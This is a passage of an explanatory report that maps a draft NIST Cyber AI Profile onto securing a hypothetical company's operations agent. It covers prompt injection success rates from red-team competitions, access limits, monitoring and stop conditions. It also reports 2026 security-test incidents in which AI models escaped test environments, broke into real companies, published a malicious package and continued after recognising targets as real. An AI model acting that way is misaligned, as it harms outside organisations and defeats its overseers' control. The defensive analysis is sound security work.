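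ID.RA-04 then covers how likely each threat is and how much harm it could do. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues list adversarial input, data leakage, data poisoning, concept drift (a change in the world that makes a model's training out of date) and feedback loops that amplify errors. For example, an agent might respond to an alert about heavy load by adding servers. If the new servers raise their own alerts, the agent adds more, which could run up a large bill overnight.

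The list under Defend contains data leakage, overreliance and excessive agency. Excessive agency means a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. It is the main weakness of the booking company's agent, and it is missing from the Secure cell.

Anyone with a web browser can take the first step of the name-field attack, so the company should not assume that the attack is unlikely. The harm depends on the agent's permissions rather than its purpose, so the team needs the inventory entry before it can estimate the harm. To keep the record current, Megas and colleagues recommend reading AI research papers as well as the usual security bulletins (ID.RA-02), because new prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in the papers.

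### Advice on agents outside the Secure column

The draft raises excessive agency, like several other points about agents, only under Defend. Across all six tables, the word "agent" or "agents" appears in 15 cells under Defend, two under Secure (PR.PS-05 on unauthorised software and PR.IR-01 on network access) and two in the general column (PR.AA-02 and PR.AA-05). It appears in no cells under Thwart, although the draft's introduction to Thwart describes attacks by agents. The Recover table does not mention agents.

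Counting mentions of agents misses some relevant advice, because the Secure cells on responsibility, threats and runtime monitoring (DE.CM-09) refer to autonomous systems or behaviour instead. Four of the 15 Defend cells mention agents only as helpers for the security team. Even so, a company that reads only the Secure column will miss practical advice in at least seven rows.

| Subcategory | Advice under Defend | The Secure cell in the same row |
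|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02, inventory of software and systems | List agents with their keys, integrations and permissions | Standard practices; embedded AI is hard to identify |
| ID.RA-04, likelihood and impact | Include excessive agency | Other risks, such as data poisoning |
| ID.RA-06, responses to risk | Define when to disable an AI system's autonomy | Standard practices |
| PR.AA-03, authentication | Take the same precautions with agents as with privileged users | Standard practices |
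| PR.AA-04, identity assertions | Sign and verify agents' claims of identity | Standard practices |
| PR.AA-05, access permissions | Review agents' privileges periodically | AI may need new permission policies |
| RS.MI-01, containing incidents | Rapidly disable a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges | Standard practices; AI can move faster than people |

Most of this advice belongs in the draft's existing column for considerations that apply to more than one Focus Area. The current arrangement could be defended because agents used in cyber defence tend to have powerful accounts, but the booking company's agent has one too.

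The draft's reading instructions make the problem worse. Megas and colleagues explain that considerations under Defend relate only to the opportunities listed in the same cell, but in four of the seven rows, including the one on inventories, the Defend cell lists no opportunities. A supplier or assessor who took that instruction literally could argue that the draft contains no advice for a business to list its ordinary agents.

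NIST may correct this. *Register Now! NIST Cyber AI Profile Virtual Working Sessions* (NIST, 2026) lists the phrasing of the priorities and considerations on the agenda for the April working session. Until a new draft appears, an organisation can solve the problem by stating in its Target Profile that the advice on agents under Defend applies to all its agents. Whoever fills in the profile should then read the Defend column in every row.

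### An entry for the operations agent

The booking company's entry might look like this on the day the team first writes it, while the agent still uses the engineer's account.

| Field | Entry | Related Subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clears monitoring alerts and carries out routine staff requests on the 40 booking servers | ID.AM-02 |
| Owner | Head of operations; the deputy is the lead on-call engineer | GV.RR-02 |
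| Model | Rented language model; supplier, version and incident contact recorded; training data unknown | GV.SC-04, GV.SC-06 |
| Other software | Control program by the operations team, with its version number and a list of libraries | GV.SC-01, GV.SC-02 |
| Tools | Monitoring system, staff request queue, script runner, cloud provider's management interface | ID.AM-02 |
| Accounts and keys | A senior engineer's administrator account (replacement due in two weeks); one key to the model supplier's service | ID.AM-02, PR.AA-01 |
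| What it can change | Everything the engineer can change, including login rights, network rules and backups | PR.AA-05 |
| What it needs to change | Four kinds of setting on the 40 booking servers | PR.AA-05 |
| What it reads | Alerts, which may contain text typed by customers; requests from any employee; output from its own scripts | ID.AM-07, ID.RA-03 |
| What leaves the company | Alert and request text, sometimes with customers' names, goes to the model supplier | ID.AM-07 |
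| Network traffic | Looks the same as the engineer's; needs its own label | ID.AM-03 |
| Supervision | Acts without approval, day and night | GV.RR-02 |
| Worst case | Deletes the servers and their backups after reading a hostile alert | ID.RA-04 |
| Last check | Date, name of the checker, and the cloud provider's key list used for comparison | ID.AM-02 |

Comparing what the agent can change with what it needs to change shows how much excessive agency it has and which permissions to remove. Writing "unknown" in the model field is more useful than leaving it blank, because a blank could mean either that nobody asked or that the supplier refused to answer.

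The owner should update the entry whenever the model, the tools or the permissions change, but people forget. Comparing the entries with the model supplier's bill each month would catch some of what they miss. If the bill shows charges for a key that isn't in any entry, the company has an unlisted agent, or at least an unlisted program that calls a model.

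## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

According to the booking company's inventory, its agent can change everything a senior engineer can, but it needs to change only four kinds of setting on 40 servers. Most of the draft's advice on removing such unneeded access is in its Protect table. How strictly the company should limit the agent's access depends partly on how often outsiders take control of agents, which researchers have measured several times in 2026.

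### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

An ordinary maintenance script does what its author wrote. If a log line contains a command, the script just copies or counts the line. Careless programs do sometimes run such text, and attackers have long exploited them by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the program's command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

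Language models have no equally dependable separation. When the booking company's agent handles an alert, this happens:

1. The control program collects the company's instructions, the alert and the results of earlier commands, and gives them all to the model as text.
2. The model works out a next step from everything it has received. Developers label the parts and train the model to distrust instructions from outsiders, which makes obeying them less likely but not impossible.
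3. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, the control program carries it out with the agent's credentials.
4. The server checks that the account has the right to make the change. It cannot check who wrote the sentence that led to it.
5. The result goes back to the model, so one misleading line can affect many later steps.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent take an action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the AI company published in September with its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a user's messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim, and any agent that reads it may follow the instruction.

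### How often attackers succeed

In January 2025, NIST published an early measurement of how often attacks can hijack an agent. Its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. New attacks that the testers developed for this model reached 81%. In another test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

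*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger test, a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen, and the attacker controlled one piece of what the agent read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

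About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Some attacks worked against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. But the average includes beginners' failed drafts, so a skilled attacker would probably succeed more than 3% of the time.

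Gray Swan then built a benchmark from attacks of this kind and ran 1,804 of them against newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with attackers succeeding 0.1% of the time when they had one try and 1.0% when they had 15. With 15 tries, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the other models.

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. For coding and desktop tasks, it therefore also used an attacking program that Gray Swan had trained on the tasks in the test. The browser test reused attacks developed against an older Claude model. These are the results for Fable 5.1.

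| Setting | Tries per task | Successes without filters | Successes with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacking program | 200 | 9.26% of tries; 31 of 40 tasks | 2.05% of tries; 18 of 40 tasks |
| Coding, stronger attacking program | 200 | 56.87% of tries; 38 of 40 tasks | 12.80% of tries; 36 of 40 tasks |
| Desktop, through the screen | 200 | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 tasks | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 tasks |
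| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% of tries; 10 of 110 tasks | None |

The filters check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter blocked actions that looked dangerous.

The coding figures cover two models, because a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking passed many of the requests to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger program came through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a hijack, though those may have been the less dangerous ones, since the safeguard had let them through. A customer gets both models in any case, so the model that reads a hostile alert may not be the one named in the contract.

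The newest figures, from *Conartist* (November 2026), are less comforting. The paper presents an attacking agent that revises its approach after each failure. It hijacked computer-using agents 32% of the time when they ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, 23% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21% on GPT-5.4 and 17% on Claude Haiku 5.5. None of these is its maker's strongest model. The best earlier methods scored about 12 to 14 percentage points lower, so an assessor who tried only those on Claude Haiku 5.5 would have measured a hijacking rate under 6%.

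The best models have clearly improved since NIST's test in January 2025. Even in February 2026, attackers given 200 tries succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when it worked through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported. By September, attacks in a similar test of Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 tasks. Purpose-built attacks still do far better than known ones. VentureBeat also compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they publish different kinds of tests, which makes it hard for buyers to compare suppliers.

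### What repeated tries do to a small risk

If an attack on an agent works 1% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a success rate *p* and *n* tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
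|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A filter that makes each attack ten times less likely to work is a big improvement, but an attacker can offset it by trying ten times as often. On the booking company's website, the attacker only has to submit one more form for each try.

Real tries are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts a similar 38% for ten tries, but over 99% for 100. Attacks never work on some tasks and work repeatedly on others. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on desktop tasks, for example, all five successful attacks in 2,800 tries came from one of the 14 tasks. The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who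 keeps repeating the same idea, but it can understate the danger from one who learns from each failure, because that attacker's success rate rises over time.

The coding results show why a company should not rely on filters alone. Against the stronger attacking program, filters cut the share of successful tries by more than three quarters, but at least one try still succeeded in 36 tasks, down from 38. An attacker who wants to delete a database needs to succeed only once. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

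If an agent's account has no permission to delete backups, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't delete them, no matter how many times they try. Staff can test this kind of access limit by attempting the forbidden change, but they can't prove that a filter will block the next attack, even if it has blocked every earlier one. Access rules can also contain mistakes, but an administrator can find and fix them.

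Access limits cannot prevent every kind of harm. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so least privilege would not have prevented this. A company needs filters, caps and human approval for this kind of harm, and access limits for everything outside the agent's job.

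### The Binance theft

An attacker who is already inside a company may be able to use its AI tools without planting text in an email or a form. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

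Binance says the theft involved a sham recruitment process, a tampered developer tool and one of its own internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). These helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its coins, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

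How much AI contributed to the theft is open to dispute. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) gives the AI tool and the fake interviews equal prominence, while EconoTimes lists the tool as one of three things that helped the attackers.

Fake recruiters and tampered downloads are old methods that a patient group could use against a company with no AI. But the tool helped the attackers get to the engineers, so tighter limits on what it could reach might have slowed or stopped them.

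The booking company has a similar weak point in its queue of staff requests. Someone who takes over a marketing assistant's laptop can ask the agent in ordinary words to open a network port. A filter that looks for hidden instructions won't catch this request because it contains none.

### What the Protect table advises

These are the rows of the Protect table that matter most for limiting an agent.

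| Subcategory | Secure / Defend / Thwart | Advice relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01, identities and credentials | 1 / 2 / 1 | Give AI systems unique identities, so that staff can trace actions to them |
| PR.AA-05, access permissions | 1 / 2 / 1 | Write separate permission policies for AI systems and give agents only what their role needs |
| PR.AT-01, general training | 1 / 1 / 1 | Teach staff about models' limitations and hostile input, and repeat the training often |
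| PR.AT-02, specialist training | 2 / 1 / 1 | Teach the people who protect AI systems about both security and AI |
| PR.DS-01, stored data | 1 / 1 / 2 | Use ordinary encryption and backups |
| PR.DS-10, data in use | 1 / 1 / 3 | Treat a model as being as sensitive as the data it learned from and can read |
| PR.PS-05, unauthorised software | 2 / 2 / 1 | Restrict, isolate, supervise or forbid agents' ability to run code |
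| PR.IR-01, access to networks | 2 / 2 / 1 | Limit agents' network access to what they need; under Defend, put a check before network changes |

Under Secure, accounts and permissions have a priority of 1, while the rows on running code and reaching networks have a 2. That ranking makes sense for AI in general, since many AI systems never run code. The booking company already has reason to treat running code as a 1, and it should do the same for network access, because a script with open network access can do harm that the permissions on the agent's account don't prevent.

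The row on unauthorised software gives conflicting advice. Its general column says not to allow automatic download or execution of code "from any system", but its Secure cell accepts that some agents will run code under supervision or in isolation. If the booking company followed the general advice literally, its agent couldn't do its job. The company should record in its Target Profile that it follows the Secure cell, so that an assessor doesn't fail it for not following the general advice.

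In the row on data in use, Megas and colleagues compare an ordinary database query, which returns only the records it specifies, with an AI search that looks for text of similar meaning. The AI search is harder to control because nobody can list in advance what it will match. A company should therefore keep secrets out of the collection an agent searches, instead of telling the agent not to repeat them. In the Defend cell, Megas and colleagues also advise organisations to minimise sensitive data in prompts and redact it while the system runs.

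At the booking company, the control program could redact alerts by replacing customers' names with a placeholder before the model sees them. The model's supplier then wouldn't receive the names, and a command typed into the name field wouldn't reach the agent. However, the agent could no longer diagnose a crash caused by an unusual character in a name.

The profile's advice on training is broad. The phrase "prompt injection" appears only once in the Protect table, in a list of training topics for specialists under Defend. The booking company's on-call engineers need something more practical, such as a drill in which a colleague plants a plausible but harmful request and sees whether they approve it.

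The table contains no direct advice to treat what an agent reads as untrusted. In an essay for a May 2026 working session, NIST proposed to fill this gap in the next draft. The proposals include treating all external content as untrusted, keeping instructions from different sources separate and putting strict checks before sensitive actions. They also cover credentials, approval and isolation in far more detail than the December draft, so they are a useful guide to the decisions that follow.

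### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can use an employee's account with no setup, but the company then cannot block the agent without also blocking the employee. Giving the agent its own account takes little effort, though someone has to review that account from then on. NIST has also written a concept paper on agent identity, but a company does not need it to give agents their own accounts.

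Even when an agent has its own account, staff could use it to make changes they have no right to make. A trainee in the sales team could ask the booking company's agent for such a change, and the server would accept it because the agent has that right. The request queue should pass on the verified name of the person asking, and the control program should look up what that person may request. The model should not decide this, since a persuasive message might change its answer.

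### How long its credentials last

A key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it, so a thief who copies it from a laptop may have months to use it. NIST prefers credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, and wants secrets kept out of prompts and code. The control program can hold the key without passing it to the model, so a hijacked model cannot print it in a reply.

Relying on a service to issue the agent's credentials adds a point of failure. If that service goes down, the agent stops working, possibly halfway through a change.

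Short-lived credentials protect well against theft but poorly against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can keep renewing its own. Tying each credential to a specific task helps. The booking company could issue a credential only when an alert is open, and make it valid for 15 minutes and only for the server named in the alert. The agent would then have no rights on the other 39 servers. NIST calls this approach zero standing privileges, meaning that an account has no lasting rights.

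### Whether it can write or only read

An agent with read-only access can investigate an alert and suggest a repair, but a person has to carry it out. The booking company would have to wake someone most nights, which is what the agent was supposed to prevent. Even if an agent can't change anything, it can leak customer records if it can read them and send messages outside the company.

A middle course is to let the model choose from a fixed list of actions. The model reads the alert and returns an action name and a server number. A simple program checks that both are allowed, then makes the change. Hostile text could still cause the wrong choice, but it couldn't add a new action to the list. The agent couldn't invent repairs for unforeseen problems, so those alerts would go to an engineer.

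### Which actions need a person's approval

Human approval is most useful for the few actions that are hard to undo or that affect many systems at once. If the agent clears 50 alerts a night and each one needs approval, the on-call engineer might as well clear them. People who have to approve everything also tend to stop reading what they approve. NIST suggests human review for high-impact and irreversible actions, along with limits on how much an agent may do before it has to ask.

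The booking company could let the agent restart or resize up to three servers an hour without asking. A fourth would need approval, and so would any change to network rules, in line with the Defend advice in PR.IR-01. The agent would have no permission to change login rights or backups, even with approval, because an engineer who has just woken up may approve a disastrous change.

The control program has to write the approval message, which has to show the exact change, the affected servers, and the alert or request that prompted it. In the Gray Swan competition, thousands of successful attacks left the agent's final reply looking normal, so an engineer who reads only the agent's explanation could approve an attacker's change.

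### Where its code runs

Running an agent's scripts directly on live servers is quick and needs no extra equipment, but a bad script can then read any file or contact any address that its account can. An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts the script to certain files, programs and connections. Engineers have to build and maintain the sandbox, and some legitimate scripts will fail until someone adds a missing permission. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and some agents have escaped their test environments, so isolating an agent doesn't justify giving it more rights.

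The booking company could restrict the agent to engineer-approved scripts on live servers. The agent would test any new script on a disposable server copy with no customer data or internet connection, then send the script and the result to the engineer. A repair that needs a new script may therefore have to wait until morning for approval.

### The agent's new limits

The company's decisions, and the costs it accepts, fit in a short table.

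| Question | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Its own, with a check on who is asking | A list of staff and permitted requests to maintain |
| Credentials | 15 minutes, for one server, while an alert or an approved request is open | The agent stops if the issuing service fails |
| Reading and writing | Four kinds of change on 40 servers; customers' text redacted | Engineers handle unfamiliar problems |
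| Approval | Above three servers an hour, and for all network changes | Occasional calls at night |
| Environment | Approved scripts on live servers; new ones only on an isolated copy | About two weeks of engineering work |

Suppose the customer with a command in the name field tries again. The control program removes the name, so the attack fails. The attacker then finds another field that nobody thought to redact, and after a few hundred tries the agent follows the instruction. It tries to run the attacker's script, but the server refuses because no engineer has approved it. Next, the attacker gets the agent to shrink the server named in the alert until it can barely run, then opens more alerts and does the same to two other servers. The fourth attempt wakes the on-call engineer, who sees a request to shrink a busy server for no good reason and rejects it. Some customers have had a slow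 website for an hour, but no servers or backups have been deleted.

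## Monitoring agents, stopping them and recovering

The booking company's new limits stopped the attacker at the fourth server, but by then three others were barely running. Good monitoring could have caught the attack at the first server. The draft's advice on detecting, stopping and recovering from such an attack is mostly in the Detect, Respond and Recover tables, with a few important rows in Identify and Protect.

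### What to log

An AI system's logs include values that ordinary system logs don't. For log records (PR.PS-04), the draft Cyber AI Profile mentions, under Secure, detection thresholds and other settings in force while a model runs. Under Defend, it recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and whether the outputs complied with policy. If an outside supplier runs the model, the customer should keep its own log of requests and responses (DE.CM-06).

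For each step its agent takes, the booking company could record:

- the full text the model received
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the control program
- the model's output and any tool request in it
- the credential used, the server's reply and the name of anyone who approved the change

With these entries, the team can tell whether a server shrank because of hostile text in an alert, a mistake by the model or a bug in the control program. If the log holds only the final command, all three causes look the same. Full logs contain customers' data, so the company has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

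### What counts as unusual

These are the Detect rows that matter most for agents.

| Subcategory | Secure / Defend / Thwart | Advice relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-01, networks | 2 / 1 / 1 | Track AI systems' traffic separately, so that staff can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event |
| DE.CM-03, staff activity | 2 / 3 / 2 | Watch for staff sharing sensitive data with AI tools |
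| DE.CM-06, outside providers | 1 / 2 / 2 | Monitor outside AI services by the usual methods |
| DE.CM-09, software and its data | 1 / 1 / 2 | Track what AI systems do; under Defend, look for unexpected file changes, calls to other services and newly created programs |
| DE.AE-02, analysis of suspicious events | 2 / 2 / 2 | Analyse hostile inputs; under Defend, have a person review the findings |
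| DE.AE-08, declaring an incident | 3 / 3 / 2 | Standard practices under Secure and Defend |

The table contains no thresholds, so each organisation has to define "unusual" for its own agents. Some events justify an investigation even if they happen only once, such as the booking company's agent requesting an action outside its list or someone using the agent's credentials from another machine.

The attack on the three servers was harder to spot because resizing servers is part of the agent's job. But the agent shrank servers that were already busy, which was odd. A useful rule therefore has to compare each change with the server's state at the time. Another rule could check whether the server responds faster or slower after the agent's repair.

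Rules like these produce false alarms. The agent handles about 50 alerts a night, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them will raise a false alarm every second night, or about 180 a year. If attackers hijack the agent once a year, roughly one alarm in 180 is real, and the on-call engineer will soon start ignoring them. The control program should therefore wake someone only for strong signals. For weak ones, it could pause the affected repair and leave it for the morning.

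### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The first was OpenAI, which said on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

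All four happened in exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular, gave them access.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
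- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck.
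- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it instead blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

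Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Isolation would not have helped because the access was deliberate.

Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August in which its model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed another company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and was still investigating, CTV News reported. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these configuration errors with OpenAI's case, in which the agent found its own way out. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini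 hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic ran its tests without the anti-hacking safeguards that its released models have, and the task was to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are poor evidence of how often a business agent would break into other companies, but they show how long such an agent can go unnoticed.

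### Which outcomes the testers missed

In the CSF's terms, most of the failures were ordinary ones.

| What went wrong | Outcome missed | Secure rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody confirmed that the test environment was cut off from the internet | PR.IR-01, access to networks; PR.PS-01, configuration | 2; 1 |
| Nobody stepped in during runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours | DE.CM-09, monitoring of software and its data | 1 |
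| Anthropic did not notice its testing partner's mistake | DE.CM-06, monitoring of outside providers | 1 |
| Anthropic found the January incident only in August | DE.AE-02, analysis of suspicious events | 2 |
| PyPI's automatic checks, not the testers, removed the malicious package | RS.MI-01, containing incidents | 2 |

The organisations that were broken into also missed intrusions. Anthropic had reached two of the three in the July report, and neither had noticed. The relevant rating for them is the 1 given to network monitoring (DE.CM-01) under Thwart.

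Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a monitor. If an agent tries to leave a test environment, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

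Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as a simulation. The booking company's monitor should therefore judge what the agent did to the servers, whatever reason the agent gave.

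In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents in which agents exceed their instructions, and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

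### When to switch off an agent's autonomy

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has decided what happens after an alarm. Outcome ID.RA-06 is that an organisation chooses, plans and tracks its responses to risk. In the Defend entry for this outcome, the draft Cyber AI Profile recommends defining in advance the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy, but it doesn't suggest any.

Because an agent that only suggests repairs is still useful, the booking company could remove its agent's freedom in stages.

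| Condition | Immediate effect | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shrinks a busy server, or a repair slows a server down | It can no longer change that server | The on-call engineer |
| It requests an action outside its list | It can suggest repairs but change nothing | The head of operations or the deputy |
| Someone uses its credentials from another machine, or its logs stop arriving | It stops completely and loses all its credentials | The head of operations, after an investigation |

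The control program has to apply these rules automatically, because a hijacked model can't be relied on to report the hijacking. The first condition would have limited the attack to one server per hostile alert. Repeated alerts about different servers could still have done harm, so a second alarm on the same night should move the agent to the next stage.

After each false alarm, an engineer has to make repairs by hand. The company can test its stop conditions on last month's logs to see how often they would have stopped the agent for no reason.

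### Why every change needs a record

ID.RA-07, which covers managing changes and exceptions, has a priority of 2 under Secure and 1 under both Defend and Thwart. In its general column, the Cyber AI Profile recommends version control for every change to an AI system's hardware, software, settings or training data.

Only testing shows how a change to an agent affects its behaviour. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually work out what a change will affect by comparing the two versions line by line, but a model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers at once. Even a new sentence in an agent's instructions, added to improve how it handles disk errors, may alter how it handles network errors.

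A new model version can behave very differently from an older one. Anthropic reports that in a follow-up simulation modelled on the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But a customer can't assume that every update is an improvement.

Before accepting a new model or new instructions, the booking company could replay 200 past alerts on an isolated copy of its servers and compare the agent's choices with those of the old version. This would catch large changes but could miss rare ones. A version that goes wrong on 1% of alerts would still pass all 200 tests about 13% of the time, since 0.99^200 is roughly 0.13. The company should therefore start the new version on a few servers and keep the old one ready. It should also ask how long the supplier will keep the old model available,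 because it can't go back to a model the supplier has withdrawn.

### NIST's mathematical result

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, treats an AI system's guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

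The theorem is about the shortest program that can print a given prompt. A short program can print one word a million times, but printing a random jumble of letters takes a program about as long as the jumble.

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, so they cannot print all the blocked prompts.
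2. Suppose the checker could prove, for one blocked prompt, that no program this short prints it. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, and print that prompt.
3. The search program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write (20 bits for a million). If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
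4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement, although it is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

This version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which have a fixed limit on prompt length. The second version assumes far fewer guardrails than possible hostile prompts.

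NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Its unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and the prompts in them are ones the policy already blocks. The theorem applies even to a filter that rejects every prompt, which is finite and lets no attack through. NIST's conclusion is probably right for any filter that people would want to use, but experiments provide better evidence for it. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, some attacks worked against every model.

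The proof also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a working attack, and Vassilev notes that it gives attackers no method for finding one. It doesn't mean that access limits, such as the ban on deleting backups, must fail.

The theorem also applies to an updated filter, because the filter is still finite. Vassilev nonetheless recommends that testers keep looking for new attacks, that developers keep blocking them, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. According to NIST, the aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

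### Containing an incident and checking backups

The draft spreads its advice on handling an incident over several tables.

| Subcategory | Secure / Defend / Thwart | Advice relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|
| ID.IM-04, incident plans | 3 / 3 / 2 | Reduce the model's access to data, tools or networks, find the fault in the logs and restore a stable version |
| RS.MA-01, work with third parties | 2 / 2 / 2 | Coordinate with AI suppliers; leaked personal data may trigger a legal duty to notify |
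| RS.MA-03, categories of incident | 2 / 1 / 1 | Create new categories for incidents involving AI |
| RS.AN-07, incident data | 1 / 2 / 2 | Keep model and data versions; under Defend, also keep inputs, outputs and chains of decisions |
| RS.MI-01, containing incidents | 2 / 3 / 2 | Under Defend, quickly disable a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges |
| PR.DS-11, backups | 2 / 3 / 3 | Keep tested copies of approved models, clean training data and settings |
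| RC.RP-01, carrying out recovery | 2 / 2 / 2 | Expect anything from new credentials to retraining the model |
| RC.RP-03, integrity of backups | 2 / 2 / 3 | Test old models for loss of accuracy; under Defend, test models and datasets for poisoning |
| RC.RP-05, integrity of restored systems | 3 / 3 / 2 | Under Defend, check for leftover poisoning and normal performance before declaring recovery complete |

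The draft's most direct instruction to disable a compromised agent is in a table entry rated 3. This is another reason for the booking company to keep its own rating of 1 for containment.

A company checking a backup needs to know whether anyone has altered the copy since the company approved it, and whether the copy was sound to begin with. It can detect changes with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, if it recorded the code when it approved the copy and kept it somewhere the agent can't write. A model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid checksum, so the company also has to test the model's behaviour.

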